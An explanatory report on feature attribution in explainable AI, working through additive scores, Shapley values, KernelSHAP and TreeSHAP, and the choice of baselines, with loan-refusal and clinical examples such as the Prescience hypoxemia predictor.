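# Feature attribution: how AI outputs are traced back to input variables, and what this tells doctors and patients

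## What a feature attribution is

A feature attribution is a number that represents how much one piece of input data contributed to one output of a predictive model. The methods that compute these numbers belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of complex models understandable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports that researchers have proposed dozens of these methods over the last decade. Medical researchers now use them with models that predict disease from records and scans.

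When a bank turns down a loan, the applicant may ask which of her details counted against her. A patient whom a hospital computer has marked as high risk could likewise ask whether the reason was age, blood pressure or the last blood test. Feature attributions address this kind of question. In the United States, a lender must by law disclose the principal reasons for refusing credit. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the rule for credit refusals, says these must be factors the lender actually considered or scored. It adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

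In this report, a model is any rule that takes a list of numbers and returns a number. The inputs are its features, such as an income, a heart rate, or the brightness of one pixel in an X-ray. The number it returns is the output, such as a credit score or a probability of dying within thirty days. These terms apply both to models that fit on an index card and to neural networks with millions of adjustable values.

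An AI model usually outputs a score, which a person or another piece of software then uses to make a decision. In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) insist on distinguishing the score from the decision. A bank can refuse credit without predicting that the person will default, and it may lend to someone with a fairly high probability of default if the interest rate is high enough. The decision also depends on costs, benefits and a threshold. Similarly, two hospital wards could receive the same 12% risk for the same patient, and only one of them might send a nurse. All the attribution methods that Fernández-Loría and colleagues knew of divide the score among the input variables and do not explain the decision.

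### A score that divides exactly

Suppose a bank scores its applicants like this, with money in thousands:

$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{income} - \text{debt} - 15 \times \text{missed payments}$$

The average applicant earns 50, owes 20 and has missed 0.2 payments, which gives 100 − 20 − 3 = 77. The refused applicant earns 40, owes 35 and has missed one payment, which gives 80 − 35 − 15 = 30. She is in effect asking how much of this 47-point gap comes from her income, how much from her debt and how much from her missed payment.

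For this score the answer is exact, because the score is additive: each feature puts in its own points, and no feature alters what another one is worth. The attribution of a feature is then its weight times the distance between the applicant's value and the average value,

$$a_i = w_i \,(x_i - \bar{x}_i).$$

| Feature | Weight | Applicant | Average | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 | 40 | 50 | −20 |
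| Debt | −1 | 35 | 20 | −15 |
| Missed payments | −15 | 1 | 0.2 | −12 |
| Total | | | | −47 |

The three attributions add up to the whole gap, with nothing left over. Specialists call this property completeness. Income counted most against her and the missed payment least, although the missed payment has by far the largest weight. The weight applies per payment, and she is only 0.8 of a payment worse than average. (The signs need some care when the example moves to a hospital. A positive attribution pushes the output up, which is good news on a credit score and bad news on a risk score.)

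The formula is uncontroversial. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2014) start from it in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, and describe it as the difference between what a feature contributes at this value and its expected contribution. Lundberg and Lee (2017) derive the same expression for linear models, assuming the features are independent, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced the widely used SHAP family of methods. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) calls the linear case the one with a "canonical definition".

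Even here, somebody has to choose a baseline, the reference point the applicant is compared with. In the table, it is the average applicant. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) treats weight times value, with no average subtracted, as a natural attribution for a single case. This amounts to comparing the applicant with a person who has no income, no debt and no missed payments, and whose score is zero. Her attributions become +80, −35 and −15. They add up to her score of 30, so completeness still holds, but income, which counted most against her when the baseline was the average applicant, is now the only feature in her favour.

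No lender would send that second list to a refused applicant, but US lenders do face a harder choice between two sensible baselines. Under the CFPB commentary, lenders may pick out the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants. For an additive score, this is exactly the calculation in the table. Lenders may also compare the applicant with those who only just passed. Suppose the pass mark is 60, and the people just above it earn 45, owe 25 and have missed 0.2 payments on average, for a score of 62. Compared with them, the refused applicant's attributions are −10 for income, −10 for debt and −12 for the missed payment. The missed payment, which came last before, is now her principal reason for refusal. A letter based on either comparison would be truthful, but it would make little sense without naming the comparison group. Sarpong and Commey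 similarly conclude that all attribution methods rely on assumptions, so anyone who publishes an attribution should publish the assumptions with it.

### What goes wrong when features interact

Most models that people want explained are not additive. Suppose the bank's rule is changed slightly, so that a missed payment lowers the score by a few points for someone with little debt and by many points for someone who owes a lot. The missed payment no longer has a single weight, so its effect on an applicant's score depends on the order in which her details replace those of the average applicant. If she has a lot of debt, the missed payment lowers the score a little when it is entered first, while debt is still at the average, and a lot when her debt is entered first. The final score is the same either way. Lundberg and Lee make the general point that the order in which features are revealed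 matters once a model is non-linear. SHAP averages a feature's effect over all the possible orders, which yields a quantity from game theory called the Shapley value.

Changing one feature at a time and measuring how far the output moves can miss features that matter. Štrumbelj and Kononenko show this with a model of two yes-or-no features whose output is 1 if either of them is 1. A ward alarm that sounds for fever or low blood pressure works the same way. If a patient has both, the alarm still sounds when either one is removed, so this method gives each an attribution of zero, even though together they set off the alarm. Measuring their effect requires removing them together as well as separately, and the number of combinations doubles with each added feature.

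### One case, or the whole model

The attributions above explain one applicant's score. A bank's auditor would more likely want to know what the score depends on across all applicants. For an additive score, the weights describe the whole model once the features are on a common scale. An applicant with exactly average income still gets an attribution of zero for income, even if income accounts for most of the differences between other applicants' scores. For more complex models, one common approach to whole-model importance measures how much predictive power each feature adds. Interactions cause the same problem here, because what a feature adds generally depends on which others are already there, as *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) points out.

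Medical papers use both kinds and do not always distinguish them clearly. The scoping review *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* found that 61 of 121 studies used some explanation method. Of these, 45 ranked features by importance and nine used SHAP. Such a ranking may reassure a hospital that is deciding whether to buy a model, but it does not explain an individual patient's score. One breast cancer study reviewed in *Explainable AI in healthcare* used SHAP to check that medically sensible variables, such as tumour size and menopausal status, drove the model's predictions, and LIME to explain the prediction for each patient. LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs near a single case.

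All of these methods work on a model after it has been built. The alternative is to build a model simple enough to read. Sarpong and Commey reserve the word interpretability for the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. The bank's three-term score is highly interpretable in this sense. Lundberg and Lee say that a simple model is its own best explanation, and offer their method for models that people cannot read, but people sometimes use such methods on simple models too. *Explainable AI in healthcare* also describes a prostate cancer project that applied SHAP to a logistic regression as a way to explain a black-box score. But a logistic regression is an additive score with a final step that turns the total into a probability, so the researchers could have calculated each biomarker's contribution to the total from the weights, as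 in the table above.

People cannot always learn why a system made a decision by reading its model. Fernández-Loría and colleagues note that a system in use may combine several models, which makes it hard to replace with one readable model. They also note that a person can understand a model as a whole without having an explanation for a particular decision.

### Explanations that are not attributions

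An attribution divides one output among the features. People also explain outputs in ways that involve no such division.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues define it as a set of features that flips the decision when reset to reference values, such as the average, and that contains no smaller set that would also flip it. The refused applicant from the earlier example needed a score of 60 to pass. Resetting her income to the average brings her to 50, resetting her debt brings her to 45, and resetting her missed payments brings her to 42, so no single reset is enough. Resetting income and debt together brings her to 65, and income and missed payments to 62, but debt and missed payments only to 57. She therefore has two counterfactual explanations, both of which include income. A reader could not work this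 out from the attributions of −20, −15 and −12 without knowing the pass mark. Approved applicants can also have counterfactuals, and *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018) uses them to show by how much these applicants passed.

Another approach is to show the user similar cases, such as five earlier photographs that resemble the current one, with their biopsy results. This does not show which parts of the picture mattered. Such explanations are rare in at least one field where one might expect them. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* counted, among 127 studies, two that used case-based reasoning and 31 that used Grad-CAM, which shows an attribution as a coloured heat map over the image.

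A language model can also give reasons in words. When asked why it rated a scan as suspicious, it will produce a fluent paragraph about irregular margins. That paragraph is another output of the model. It may describe what led to the rating, but no arithmetic ties it to the rating in the way that −20, −15 and −12 are tied to −47. *An Explainable Multimodal Framework for Breast Ultrasound Report Generation Using Vision-Language Transformers* argues that a plausible report is not enough, and that systems that write whole radiology reports should also provide evidence of which image regions and clinical attributes contributed to the text. The paper uses the attribution methods Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP to provide that evidence.

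### Four questions to ask of an attribution

A feature attribution is meant to show what the model used. For the bank's additive score it certainly does, because the attributions come straight from the formula. For a neural network, they come from a method with its own assumptions, and they can be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is how closely an attribution matches what the model does, and researchers have devised tests for it. It is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how closely the attribution matches what a human expert would point to. A heat map that highlights the tumour is plausible, but the model may have relied on something else.

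Changing the feature with the largest attribution may not be enough to reverse a decision. The refused applicant's income has the largest attribution, but an average income would still leave her ten points short. Other changes would alter the output but are not ones the person can make. Fernández-Loría and colleagues imagine a system that warns a man of a high risk of heart attack but would not have warned him if he had been a woman. Telling him this would explain the warning correctly but would not help him.

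Changing an input and running the program again can show what causes a computer's output, but Fernández-Loría and colleagues stress that the result does not necessarily reveal anything about causes outside the computer, such as the cause of an illness. Suppose a risk score rises with the number of blood tests a patient has had this week. The tests may receive a large attribution, but cancelling them would not make the patient healthier. Sarpong and Commey count confusing these two kinds of cause among the major sources of misinterpretation where the stakes are high.

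A doctor could understand a perfectly faithful attribution and still treat the patient exactly as before, or she could follow a wrong recommendation more readily because it came with reasons. Only observing people at work can show which happens, and in some fields nobody has done this. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies of AI for scans at the bedside or in the clinic. Fifteen did not mention explanations, three used them only during development, and two showed them to users. None tested whether clinicians understood the explanations or whether the explanations influenced their decisions.

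## Dividing a loan refusal among its causes: the Shapley value

The bank's first score divided exactly because each detail was worth the same whatever the others were. Suppose the bank replaces it with a model that predicts the risk of default in percent, so that a high number now counts against the applicant, and suppose that her details interact. Knowing nothing about her, the model puts the risk at 20%. Knowing her income, her debt and her missed payment, it puts the risk at 74%, and the bank refuses the loan. The table gives the prediction for every selection of details. (A real model needs all its inputs, so somebody has to decide what to put in place of the unknown ones. The table takes that decision as made.)

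| Details known | Predicted risk (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Income | 26 |
| Debt | 32 |
| Missed payment | 38 |
| Income and debt | 44 |
| Income and missed payment | 44 |
| Debt and missed payment | 56 |
| All three | 74 |

The attributions have to account for the 54 points between 20 and 74. Revealing her details one at a time credits each with the rise that follows, and the order again matters: debt adds 12 points if it comes first (from 20 to 32) and 30 if it comes last (from 44 to 74). Three details can come in six orders:

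| Order of revealing | Income | Debt | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, missed payment | 6 | 18 | 30 |
| Income, missed payment, debt | 6 | 30 | 18 |
| Debt, income, missed payment | 12 | 12 | 30 |
| Debt, missed payment, income | 18 | 12 | 24 |
| Missed payment, income, debt | 6 | 30 | 18 |
| Missed payment, debt, income | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Average | 11 | 20 | 23 |

Each row adds up to 54, so the averages do too. These averages are the Shapley values of her three details, and by this measure the missed payment is the main reason for the refusal, with debt close behind. None of the averages appears in the column above it. Income's average is 11, for example, but in each row it adds 6, 12 or 18 points, depending on which other details the model already has.

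Lloyd Shapley published the general formula in 1953, for games in which players cooperate and then have to share what they have won. With features in place of players, it reads:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*N* is the set of all *n* features, *S* is a group of features already known before feature *i* is added, and *v*(*S*) is the prediction from that group, shown in one line of the first table. The bracket is how much adding *i* changes the prediction. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. For debt, the fraction is 1/3 when nothing is known yet, 1/6 when only income or only the missed payment is known, and 1/3 when both are. Debt's Shapley value is therefore 12/3 + 18/6 + 18/6 + 30/3 = 20, as in the table of orders.

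Another calculation gives the same numbers and shows more clearly how the averaging treats interactions. On their own, income adds 6 points, debt 12 and the missed payment 18, or 36 in all. The other 18 points, a third of the gap, arise only in combination. Income and debt together add 6 points more than the sum of their separate effects, debt and the missed payment also add 6 more, and income and the missed payment add nothing extra. The last 6 points appear only when all three details are known. The Shapley value splits each of these surpluses equally among the details that produce it, so income gets 6 + 3 + 2 = 11, debt gets 12 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 20, and the missed payment gets 18 + 3 + 2 = 23.

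### Conditions for sharing money, applied to explanations

An equal split of every surplus looks fair, but so might other rules. The usual argument for Shapley's is that no other rule meets all four of these conditions:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole amount (completeness under another name).
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
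- Additivity: if the players take part in two games, their shares in the combined game are the sums of their shares in the separate ones.

Business partners dividing a profit would probably accept all four, but it is less obvious that someone explaining a prediction should. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue that several problems arise when a method for dividing money is used to explain predictions.

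Partners need efficiency because any undistributed money would have to go somewhere, but an explanation can leave part of the total unassigned to any single feature. The bank could tell the applicant that her income accounts for 6 points, her debt for 12, her missed payment for 18 and their combinations for the remaining 18. This is more informative than the division into 11, 20 and 23, but the list grows quickly with the number of features. A model with 100 features has 4,950 pairs, as well as triples and larger combinations.

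Kumar and colleagues also doubt that people want an outcome divided among its causes. Drawing on research into how people explain things to one another, they describe a beetle species in which either of two mutations makes the wings grow long, but only at certain temperatures. When asked why a beetle has long wings, people prefer to cite the temperature, which is necessary, over either mutation, since the other mutation would have had the same effect. Kumar and colleagues see a basic conflict between this preference and dividing the credit among all three causes. The conflict is milder than they suggest, at least for a beetle with both mutations, because the Shapley value still gives the preferred explanation the most credit: two thirds for the temperature and one sixth for each mutation. For a beetle with only one mutation, however, the temperature and the mutation get half each.

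Symmetry becomes doubtful when one feature causes another. If the applicant missed her payment because her income fell, one might want to trace the refusal back to her income. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Frye, Feige and Rowat to give up symmetry and average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. Three of the six orders in the loan example put income before the missed payment, and averaging over them gives 8 for income, 20 for debt and 26 for the missed payment. Income's share falls because features in this table tend to add more when they come late. Moving credit towards income would require changing the table itself, so that the entry for low income alone already reflected a higher chance of missed payments. This requires knowing how the features are related, and Kumar and colleagues consider the method's sensitivity to such knowledge a significant limitation.

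The null-player condition, which assigns no blame to a detail that never changes the prediction, is the hardest to fault. Researchers do disagree about a feature that the model ignores but that closely tracks one it uses, because whether it counts as null depends on how one fills in the table. The converse of the condition does not hold, since a feature with large effects that cancel out can also have a Shapley value of zero. Suppose a sickness score is 5 for fever alone or cough alone, and 0 for both or neither. If a patient has both symptoms, each gets an attribution of zero, although removing either one would raise the score by 5.

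Additivity has drawn the most criticism. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that calls it "not nearly so innocent as the other two", meaning symmetry and the null player. They drop it and consider a rule that gives nothing to null players and divides everything equally among the rest. This rule meets the other three conditions. In the loan example, it would give 18 points each to income, debt and the missed payment. It would also give equal shares in an additive model, however different the weights. Such a rule would be useless as an explanation, so additivity does contribute something.

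Kumar and colleagues say it contributes good behaviour on additive models, but they show that on other kinds of model the Shapley value can be just as uninformative as the equal split. Their example is a model that multiplies its features, which are independent and each have an average of zero. Suppose a person's values are 1, 2 and 12, so the output is 24. The expected product is zero as long as any feature is unknown, so the whole 24 appears when the last feature is revealed, whichever that is. Each feature therefore gets 8, even though one value is twelve times another.

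The three eights can be defended. Resetting any one of the features to its average brings the output to zero, so by that standard they matter equally. But Kumar and colleagues consider a reader who wants to know which change would move the prediction most. Adding 1 to the smallest value would double the output to 48, while adding 1 to the largest would raise it only to 26. The equal attributions don't show this difference.

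One can also derive the Shapley value without assuming additivity. Lundberg and Lee rely on a 1985 result by the economist Peyton Young, which uses a condition they call consistency. This condition requires that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every group, the feature's attribution must not fall. Consistency is easier to defend than additivity as a requirement for explanations, and the equal split violates it. Suppose the bank revises its model so that debt always adds 6 points fewer, while the effects of income stay the same. The gap shrinks from 54 to 48, and the equal split cuts income's share from 18 to 16 anyway. The Shapley value leaves income at 11 and takes all 6 points from debt. Consistency weakens the objection that the formula rests on a mathematical convenience, but it does not change the result for the multiplying model, where the three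 attributions are still 8 each.

Lundberg and Lee also tried to check the formula against people's intuitions. They told members of the public recruited online about a sickness score that was 5 for either fever or cough alone and 2 for both together, and asked them to divide the credit for a score of 2 between the two symptoms. In another task, three men earned 5 dollars because the best of them had answered five questions correctly, while the second had answered four and the third none. The Shapley value gives 3 dollars to the first man, 2 to the second and nothing to the third. The participants' most common answers agreed much better with the Shapley values than with the output of two competing methods. This is some evidence that people find the division natural, but both tasks asked them to share out credit, so participants could not say if they would rather have been told about the interaction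 between fever and cough.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that the framework is ill-suited as a general way to measure feature importance. Sarpong and Commey argue that when two methods disagree, asking which is correct usually amounts to asking which conditions one prefers. The loan example fits the second view better. If each detail must get one number and the numbers must add up to 54 points, then 11, 20 and 23 are a sound answer. But the four conditions don't give a reason to divide the points this way, and an applicant who wants to know which of her details made each other worse would learn more from the eight lines of the first table.

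The Shapley value is also unique only for a given model. In *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) trained four kinds of model to recognise who had had a heart attack, using ten features of 1,500 people from UK Biobank, a large health database. The models were about equally accurate, but when the researchers ranked the features with SHAP, body mass index came last in two models, seventh in another and third in the fourth. If a hospital chose among the four on accuracy alone, its choice would also determine what its doctors read about the importance of body weight.

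### How software avoids the full calculation

The number of combinations doubles with every added feature, so a model with *n* features needs 2 to the power of *n* predictions for each person. Ten features need 1,024 predictions, and thirty need more than a billion. Software therefore has to estimate the Shapley values or exploit the model's structure.

The plainest way to estimate them is to draw some orders at random, reveal the features in those orders and average the results. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP, which works with any model, gets similar accuracy from fewer predictions by estimating all the attributions together. It proceeds as follows:

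1. Choose a number of groups of features to treat as known.
2. For each group, run the model with the person's own values for the known features and values from other people's records for the rest, and average the outputs.
3. Give each group a weight that depends only on its size.
4. Fit an additive formula to these outputs, with one number per feature, so that the weighted squared errors are as small as possible. The fitted numbers are the estimated Shapley values.

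The weights in the third step make the method work. With *M* features, a group of size *s* gets the weight

$$\pi(s) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

The weight is infinite for the empty group and the full group, which forces the additive formula to match the starting and final predictions exactly. Among the other groups, the smallest and largest have the most weight. With fifteen features, a group of one or fourteen has about 1,700 times the weight of a group of seven. A single feature's effect is easier to isolate when the group is nearly empty or nearly full, whereas the output for a group of seven mixes the effects of many features.

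The loan example is small enough to work out the regression by hand. The six groups of one or two details all have the same weight, and the three attributions must add up to 54. Income adds 6 points when it comes first and 18 when it comes last, and the number that fits both best is their average, 12. The same averaging gives 21 for debt (from 12 and 30) and 24 for the missed payment (from 18 and 30). These averages sum to 57, which is 3 too many, so the best fit that adds up to 54 subtracts one point from each. The regression therefore gives 11 for income, 20 for debt and 23 for the missed payment, the same numbers as the six orders.

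For larger models, KernelSHAP uses only a sample of the groups, so its results are estimates that can differ each time it is used. Lundberg and Lee tested it on two decision trees, one that used all of its 10 features and one that used only 3 of 100. On both trees, it reached a given accuracy with fewer runs of the model than the random-order method. They also compared it with LIME, which also fits an additive formula but chooses its weights by rule of thumb. LIME's numbers could differ considerably from the Shapley values, however many times the model was run.

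TreeSHAP, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee published in 2018, works only for models built from decision trees, which include many models for hospital records and loan applications. A decision tree sends each case down a series of yes-or-no splits to a leaf, an endpoint that holds a prediction. According to Kumar and colleagues, TreeSHAP fills in the missing predictions from the proportions of training cases that ended up in each leaf, so it does not need to run the model on invented applicants.

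Suppose a tree first splits applicants by whether they have missed a payment. Of 100 past borrowers, 80 had not, and for them the tree predicts a 10% risk. It splits the other 20 by debt, predicting 60% for the 5 with high debt and 20% for the 15 with low debt. The new applicant has a missed payment and high debt, so her prediction is 60%. To find the prediction with only her debt known, the algorithm follows both branches at the first split, weighted by the share of past borrowers in each, and her own branch at the second. This gives 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20. With only the missed payment known, it follows her branch first and then both, which gives 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 20 = 30. With nothing known, the prediction is 14. Averaged over the two orders in which the facts can be added, the missed payment gets 28 points and debt gets 18, which together make up the difference between 14 and 60.

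Doing this separately for every group of features would again double the work with each added feature. TreeSHAP instead goes down the tree once and keeps a running count, sorted by size, of the groups that would lead to each branch. The work then grows with the number of leaves and the square of the tree's depth. A typical model adds up the outputs of hundreds of trees, and the additivity condition lets the software calculate the attributions for each tree separately and then sum them.

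### Prescience: Shapley values in the operating theatre

One of the first medical systems to show Shapley values to doctors came from the same research group. *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) describes Prescience, which predicts low blood oxygen in patients under general anaesthesia. A monitor shows when a patient's oxygen has dropped, but by then the anaesthesiologist can only react. Prescience estimates the risk that it will drop to 92% or below in the next five minutes. Before surgery, a second version estimates the risk of this happening at any point in the operation. The team built and evaluated both with records of 53,126 procedures at two hospitals.

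The five-minute model has 3,905 features, far too many to calculate Shapley's full formula. The team grouped features that came from the same source, so that several running averages of one sensor's readings counted as a single player. They then calculated only the terms with the largest weights in the formula, and filled in unknown values from 20 representative records. Their server calculated each set of attributions in less than five seconds.

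The display showed the patient's risk as a multiple of the normal odds. A bar showed the factors behind it, with purple for those that raised the risk and green for those that lowered it. In the team's example, the odds are 2.4 times normal. A normal pulse multiplies them by 0.75, a low tidal volume (the amount of gas the patient exhales per breath) by 1.4, a high body mass index by 1.9 and all other factors together by 1.2. The factors multiply because the team calculated the attributions on the logarithm of the odds, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers. A more detailed view showed the contributions minute by minute. In one recorded operation, the risk rose suddenly, the display attributed most of the rise to a fall in tidal volume, and the patient's oxygen dropped soon afterwards.

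To test the system, the team replayed recorded operations on a website to five practising anaesthesiologists, who estimated the risk for 198 patients before surgery and at 523 moments during it. Each doctor had Prescience's help for about half of the cases, and two groups of doctors got help on opposite halves, so nobody judged the same case twice. The team measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a doctor rated a case in which the oxygen dropped as riskier than one in which it did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

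| | Before surgery | During surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesiologists alone | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Anaesthesiologists with Prescience | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Prescience alone | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The University of Washington (2018) announced these results as improvements of 16 and 12 percent in the doctors' ability to predict a patient's risk. The figures match the differences in AUC, so they describe how much more often the doctors would rank a pair of cases correctly, not how many more oxygen drops they would foresee. The cases during surgery were also unusually hard because the researchers had picked ones such as a patient whose oxygen was stable for ten minutes and then fell.

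The experiment could not show whether the explanations contributed to these gains. Doctors who had help always saw both the risk estimate and the factors behind it, so the whole improvement could have come from the estimate. The last row of the table makes this quite plausible, because a doctor who ignored the coloured bar and copied the estimate would have scored 0.83 before surgery, well above the 0.76 that the assisted doctors reached. Lundberg and colleagues also observe that when doctors moved away from Prescience's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. The explanations may have persuaded some doctors to trust the estimate, or given others a reason to override it when they should not have. A third condition with the estimate alone would have let the team measure the effect of the explanations.

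The test also didn't examine whether the explanations helped doctors choose treatments, which was their main purpose. The anaesthesiologists who advised the project had wanted to know why a patient was at risk, and the team expected the answer to help them decide what to do, but the doctors in the experiment only made forecasts. Lundberg and colleagues extrapolated from these forecasts to the paper's best-known figure, that Prescience could help American anaesthesiologists anticipate 2.4 million more episodes a year, assuming that doctors currently anticipate 15% of episodes. They add that many of the episodes may be preventable, because drugs and settings under the anaesthesiologist's control account for 20% of the model's risk prediction. That 20% describes their effect on the model's output, and it would take a trial to show that changing them keeps patients' oxygen up.

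The team called for trials during live operations, and the university said in 2018 that the system was not quite ready for operating rooms. Wang, Song and Wang (2026) reviewed prediction models in anaesthesiology in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*. They found that SHAP had become the dominant way to explain these models, but that the models were still largely unused at the bedside.

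## What it means to leave a feature out

The loan example included a prediction based only on the applicant's debt, without specifying which values replaced her income and her missed payment. Different replacements can lead to very different attributions.

Take a model that uses both numbers of a blood pressure reading: the systolic pressure, when the heart contracts, and the diastolic, when it relaxes. A patient's reading is 95 over 60. To find out what the model would predict from the systolic pressure alone, the software can do one of three things:

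- Fixed value: run the model once, with 95 and a preset diastolic pressure such as 80.
- Marginal: run the model many times, with 95 and the diastolic pressures of other patients, whatever their systolic pressures were, and average the outputs.
- Conditional: do the same, but only with the diastolic pressures of patients whose systolic pressure was also about 95.

Write *f* for the model, *x* for the patient's values, *b* for the preset values and *X* for the values of a randomly chosen person. If *S* is the group of known features and *S̄* the rest, the prediction *v*(*S*) that goes into the Shapley formula is one of these:

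$$f(x_S, b_{\bar S}) \qquad\quad \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] \qquad\quad \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) points out that each of these produces genuine Shapley values, and that the results can differ greatly. The proof that only one division meets the four conditions therefore doesn't help us choose among them. The paper also shows that the marginal and conditional versions agree when the features are independent, so the choice between those two matters only when features are correlated, as the two blood pressures are.

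### A feature and its copy

Suppose a hospital records fever twice, once on the nurse's chart and once on an admission form, and the two entries always match. Each entry is 1 for fever and 0 for no fever, and half of all patients have a fever. The model outputs the chart entry and does not use the form. For a patient with a fever, the output is 1, while the average output across all patients is 0.5. The attributions have to account for the difference of 0.5.

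| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prediction with only the chart known | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction with only the form known | 0.5 | 1 |
| Prediction with both known | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution of the chart | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Attribution of the form | 0 | 0.25 |

The difference comes from the third line. The marginal version combines this patient's form with a random patient's chart, which shows a fever half the time. The conditional version uses only patients with a fever on the form, whose charts all show one too. In the conditional version, the form therefore adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes last, which averages to 0.25.

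*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses this example, without the hospital setting, to argue that the conditional version is a mistake because it gives half the credit to a feature the model never reads. The argument relies on a distinction from the study of causes, between seeing a value and setting it. If we see a fever on the form, we can infer that the chart shows one too, but typing a 1 into the program's field for the form doesn't change the field for the chart. Asking what an input does to the output means asking what happens when we set it, and averaging over the other fields as they naturally occur gives exactly the marginal version. This argument requires only that a program's inputs determine its output, so we don't need to know what causes fever.

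Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a real dataset. They trained a linear model on records of diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress within a year. The model used only three of the ten features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The conditional version also gave attributions to the other seven. They worry that an auditor reviewing a lender's model for fairness could see a large attribution for a sensitive feature that the lender had removed, and wrongly conclude that the model still used it.

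The marginal version has a different weakness because it runs the model on people who cannot exist. It may combine this patient's systolic pressure of 95 with someone else's diastolic pressure of 100, although systolic pressure is by definition the higher of the two. This does little harm with a linear model. But a neural network or a set of decision trees was not trained on any such patients, so its output for them may be arbitrary, and the average still includes it.

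Suppose a second model in the fever example reads the form and ignores the chart. The two models agree on every patient the hospital admits, because the fever entries on the form and chart always match. But the marginal version gives 0.5 to the document each model reads and 0 to the other, because it also uses the models' outputs for cases where only one document records a fever. The conditional version gives 0.25 to each document for both models. A doctor who wants to know which facts about the patient mattered may prefer the conditional version, because the relevant fact is the fever, whichever document the model reads. An auditor looking for indirect discrimination might even want the kind of attribution that Sundararajan and Najmi warn about, because it can draw attention to a feature that the model does not read but that closely tracks one it does.

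The conditional version is also hard to compute, because it requires data on other people who resemble the patient in the known features. Sundararajan and Najmi describe what happens if the software counts only exact matches. Blood measurements with several decimals rarely match between patients, so knowing any one of them may leave nobody in the comparison except the patient herself. Whichever feature comes first then accounts for the entire difference from the average, and averaging over all orders gives every feature the same attribution. A tiny amount of random noise in the diabetes data would be enough to give sex and body mass index identical attributions. The software can accept near matches instead, but Sundararajan and Najmi got different attributions depending on whether "near" meant a tenth or a fifth of a standard deviation.

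Janzing and colleagues also compared the two versions numerically. In one test, they repeatedly trained linear models on smartphone sensor data and compared the attributions with the formula from the additive bank score. The marginal version matched the formula more closely. But for a linear model, that formula gives the marginal Shapley value, apart from sampling error, so the test measures how far apart the two versions are and cannot establish which is right.

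The most widely used software has mostly followed the marginal approach, partly by accident. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, then assumed independent features to make the calculation feasible, which turned it into the marginal version. Janzing and colleagues argue that this approximation was the correct method, and wrote partly to stop others from "improving" it. They note that the SHAP package's code for tree models had meanwhile changed to match their view. I think their case is stronger for someone who wants to know what a program does with its inputs, though the answer will depend partly on how the program treats inputs that nobody has checked.

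### Choosing the comparison group

The marginal and conditional versions both draw replacement values from other people. As with the additive score, the choice of those people can change the main reason given for a refusal. Suppose a bank refuses any applicant whose predicted risk of default is above 25%. Its model predicts 10% for someone with low debt and no missed payments, 20% for high debt alone, 30% for a missed payment alone, and 60% for both. Of the ten people who have applied so far, the bank approved two with neither problem and two with only high debt, and refused six with only a missed payment. A new applicant has both high debt and a missed payment, and the bank wants to explain her 60% risk with the marginal version.

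| | Compared with all ten | Compared with the four approved |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with nothing known (%) | 24 | 15 |
| Prediction with only debt known (%) | 44 | 20 |
| Prediction with only missed payment known (%) | 36 | 45 |
| Prediction with both known (%) | 60 | 60 |
| Attribution of debt | 22 | 10 |
| Attribution of missed payment | 14 | 35 |

When the applicant is compared with everyone who applied, her debt is the main reason she was refused a loan. Missed payments are common in that group, so hers does not stand out. Her missed payment becomes by far the larger reason when she is compared only with the people who got a loan, because none of them had missed one.

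A lender can also choose a comparison that suits the reader. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest comparing a refused applicant with a baseline that shares her values for everything she cannot change, such as her age. Age then gets an attribution of zero, and the explanation contains only things she has some control over. But if the model did lower her score because of her age, the explanation would not show it, and she would need a different baseline to find out. Sundararajan and Najmi acknowledge that choosing a baseline, and keeping it in mind when reading the result, puts an extra burden on people. Where no single baseline is compelling, they suggest averaging over many, as the marginal version does.

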